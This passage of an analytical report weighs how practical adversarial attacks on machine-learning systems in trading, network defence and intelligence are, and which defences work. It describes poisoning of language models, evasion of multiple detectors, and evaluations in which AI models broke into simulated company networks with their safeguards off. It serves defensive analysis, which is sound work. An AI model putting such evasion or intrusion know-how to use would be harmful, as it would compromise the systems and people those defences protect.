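Grosse and colleagues conclude that research assumes too much in the attacker's favor, and they recommend studying attacks that need fewer than 100 queries. Their figures suggest that this would make only a small difference, since an attack that needs 1,000 queries would be possible on about 24% of the systems and one that needs 100 on about 29%. Most systems allow either very few queries or an unlimited number. Many allow none, and attacking those requires a transfer attack.

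Evtimov and colleagues argue, from their experience evaluating a widely used AI product, that most real attackers cannot make the tiny, precise input changes that many published attacks require.

About 72% of the survey's participants said that outsiders could not reach their training data. But at least 42% of those systems took some of their data from public sources, where an attacker might plant poisoned material before the company collects it. Nearly half of all participants also adapted models that someone else had trained. Most of the published poisoning attacks that Grosse and colleagues considered alter 10% to 30% of the training data, and few companies take that much from public sources. Using a small share of public data offers less protection, however, if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for language models.

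Finance and insurance accounted for only 4.8% of the sample, or about 13 people, so the survey provides little evidence about trading. It may also understate how exposed such systems are. A trading firm could truthfully answer that no outsider can query its model, although anyone with a trading account can change what the model reads. The same is true of an intrusion detector, which has to read an intruder's packets. The answers also date from the spring and summer of 2023, before many companies had connected language models to email, code and payments.

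### Trading: order limits and halts

A trading firm can follow Raff and colleagues' advice by limiting what a wrong decision costs. Order limits and trading halts both do this.

These limits lower *k* in the formula. Suppose a trade based on false news costs eight times as much as an ordinary mistake. With attacks at 1% and accuracy at 95%, a robust model would be worth up to 7.1 points of accuracy. Wang and Saxena's proposed cap would cut the agent's purchase from $16,000 to $2,000, which would lower *k* from 8 to about 1 if ordinary mistakes cost the same as before. The robust model would then be worth less than one point. This is the most convincing case for the system-design argument, because a few lines of ordinary code provide most of the benefit of a robust model.

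There is little evidence, though, that limits work against attackers. The five-second pause in 2010 is the best case for halts, but the crash it stopped was not caused by anyone deceiving a model. No one seems to have tested a cap against false news. The closest result is that Wang and Saxena's attacks succeeded less often when the agent had more cautious trading settings.

A cap also reduces what the owner can earn from true news, and a halt stops everyone from trading, including honest sellers. If the cap applies to each news item, an attacker could use eight different false reports to bring about the original $16,000 purchase, so a cap on each stock over several days would be safer. Neither measure does much about small losses that recur all day, such as those of the market maker in Miot's simulation. A halt also does nothing about a price move as small as the one the false White House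 report caused in 2013.

### Network defence: several detectors

Using several detectors makes an attack less likely to succeed, but it can also multiply false alarms. Suppose a network carries a million harmless connections a day and has three detectors whose mistakes are independent. Each detector catches 70% of disguised attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless connections.

| When the system raises an alert | Disguised attacks missed | False alarms a day |
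| --- | --- | --- |
| One detector alone flags the connection | 30% | 10,000 |
| Any of the three flags it | 2.7% | About 29,700 |
| At least two of the three flag it | 21.6% | About 300 |

The second rule catches nearly all the attacks but produces far more alerts than the staff can handle. The third misses more than a fifth of the attacks but cuts false alarms by 97%, which would let the operator make each detector more sensitive. For most networks, something like the third is probably the only practical option.

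Real detectors make many of the same mistakes. Alatawi built adversarial examples on one neural network and tested them on 15 detectors, which they evaded more than half the time on average. Three models that read the same flow measurements may therefore miss much the same attacks. Detectors that read different data should do better. If one watches network traffic, another the programs running on each computer, and a third when and where people log in, padding packets to fool the first does nothing to fool the other two.

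The best evidence for such layers comes from Facebook's four-layer spam detector and the Proofpoint filter, whose other parts kept working when researchers fooled one model. Both accounts come from the defending company or its staff. An intruder with a stolen password who behaves like an ordinary employee may still get past every layer.

Frequent retraining is another of Raff and colleagues' suggestions, and elShehaby and Matrawy's experiment gives it some support.

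### Intelligence analysis: confirming sources

Checking data against other sources works best when honest sources should agree exactly. A trading firm that compares prices from several brokers can spot altered data at once, because a genuine trade has only one price. Honest news reports differ, so comparing them is less conclusive, even when they were written independently.

The best measurements are for two defences that Zhang and Stadie combined. Together they worked against a handful of false articles, but they discarded 39% of the genuine news and failed against subtly altered articles. No public experiment has measured how much protection an analyst's own checks add. Their main drawback is that they take time, which is scarcest when a warning is urgent.

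Raff and colleagues also suggest digital signatures as a safeguard. Software computes a code from each item of data and its label when the item enters the archive. If anyone changes either later, the code no longer matches, and the organisation can go back to an earlier copy. This would protect an agency's archive from an intruder who edits old reports. It would also have stopped the false account records that cost one of Yan and colleagues' trading agents 61% of its money. But a signature shows only that nobody has changed a document since it arrived, so an article that was false when the agency collected it would still pass the check.

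### Whether cheap AI attackers change the calculation

Much of the sceptical case depends on skilled attacks requiring a lot of resources, and that is changing quickly. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had strong security controls, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. In April, the best model had completed a much easier simulation in only three of ten attempts.

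Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the costs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median cost | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |

At $100 an hour, $168 would buy less than two hours of a human specialist's time. AISI estimated that even the easier simulation would take a person about 20 hours.

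These runs show how cheaply a model can break into a network, but not whether it can avoid detection. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching, that the model's safeguards were off and that a setup error gave it a head start. Without a security team, a noisy intruder would have done as well as a quiet one. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders, because models may soon solve nearly every test without them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* included evasion among three kinds of short challenge. The model solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once, but an intruder who needs several tries may set off an alert on the first.

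Low costs matter most for attacks that usually fail. If an attempt costs *c* and works with probability *q*, the expected cost per success is *c* ÷ *q*. An attack that works once in 100 tries would cost $16,800 per success at $168 a try, but $500,000 if each try took $5,000 of a specialist's time. Many thefts would be worth $16,800 but not $500,000. This weakens the case for dismissing an attack only because it takes skill or patience.

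AI lowers the cost of some parts of an adversarial attack much more than others. It can help an attacker build a substitute model, rewrite malicious traffic or produce a thousand false articles, but it does not reduce the money needed to place $24,000 of misleading orders or prevent the exchange from knowing whose account placed them. Nor does it let an intruder see whether an alert went off. The claim that attacks are impractical is therefore stronger when it is based on attackers' lack of access or feedback than when it is based on the cost of labour.

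Cheaper labour also helps people who attack in ordinary ways, so they may have no more reason than before to use adversarial examples. The observations of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre so far fit this. In September 2026 it had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the progress of AI. By late November it reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency said cheap, capable open models had helped to lower attackers' costs, but that none of the weaknesses they were exploiting were new.

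Open models matter because their developers cannot switch them off or monitor how people use them. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that they are about seven months behind the leading closed models on AISI's easier simulation. If that gap held, criminals could have an open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-2027. AISI warns that the past gap does not show whether open models will make the same jumps in ability that closed models made recently.

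Defenders are using AI too. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Most organisations still have enough ordinary weaknesses for attackers to exploit, but if these become scarce, attackers will have more reason to target AI models, as Raff and colleagues predict for the long run.

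### Attacks that nobody noticed

Surveys and reviews can include only the attacks that somebody noticed. Grosse and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they would be to notice an attack. The answers centred on 50, with about half between 25 and 75, and the researchers discarded the question because the answers were so uninformative. People who have never knowingly seen an attack have no good basis for estimating whether they would notice one.

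A low number of reported attacks is hard to interpret because victims may not notice an attack. If 2% of companies report an attack on an AI system, perhaps 2% were attacked and all noticed, or perhaps 40% were attacked and one in 20 noticed. Reviews of published incidents have the same weakness. Raff and colleagues searched for black-box and gray-box poisoning cases and found none, which they attribute to the difficulty of such attacks. But successful attacks may also have gone unnoticed, since a poisoned model may look like one that just makes mistakes.

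Their proposed random audits would produce better evidence. A company would pick decisions at random and have experts check each one thoroughly. If 300 decisions contain no attack, attacks probably affect less than 1% of all decisions. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 checks, which few companies could afford. The experts would also have to be able to recognise an attack.

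A company can measure how well its staff notice attacks by planting some of its own. If they notice five out of 100, the company should assume that there have been about 20 times as many real attacks of the same kind as it has recorded. This correction does not apply to kinds of attack that the testers did not think to plant.
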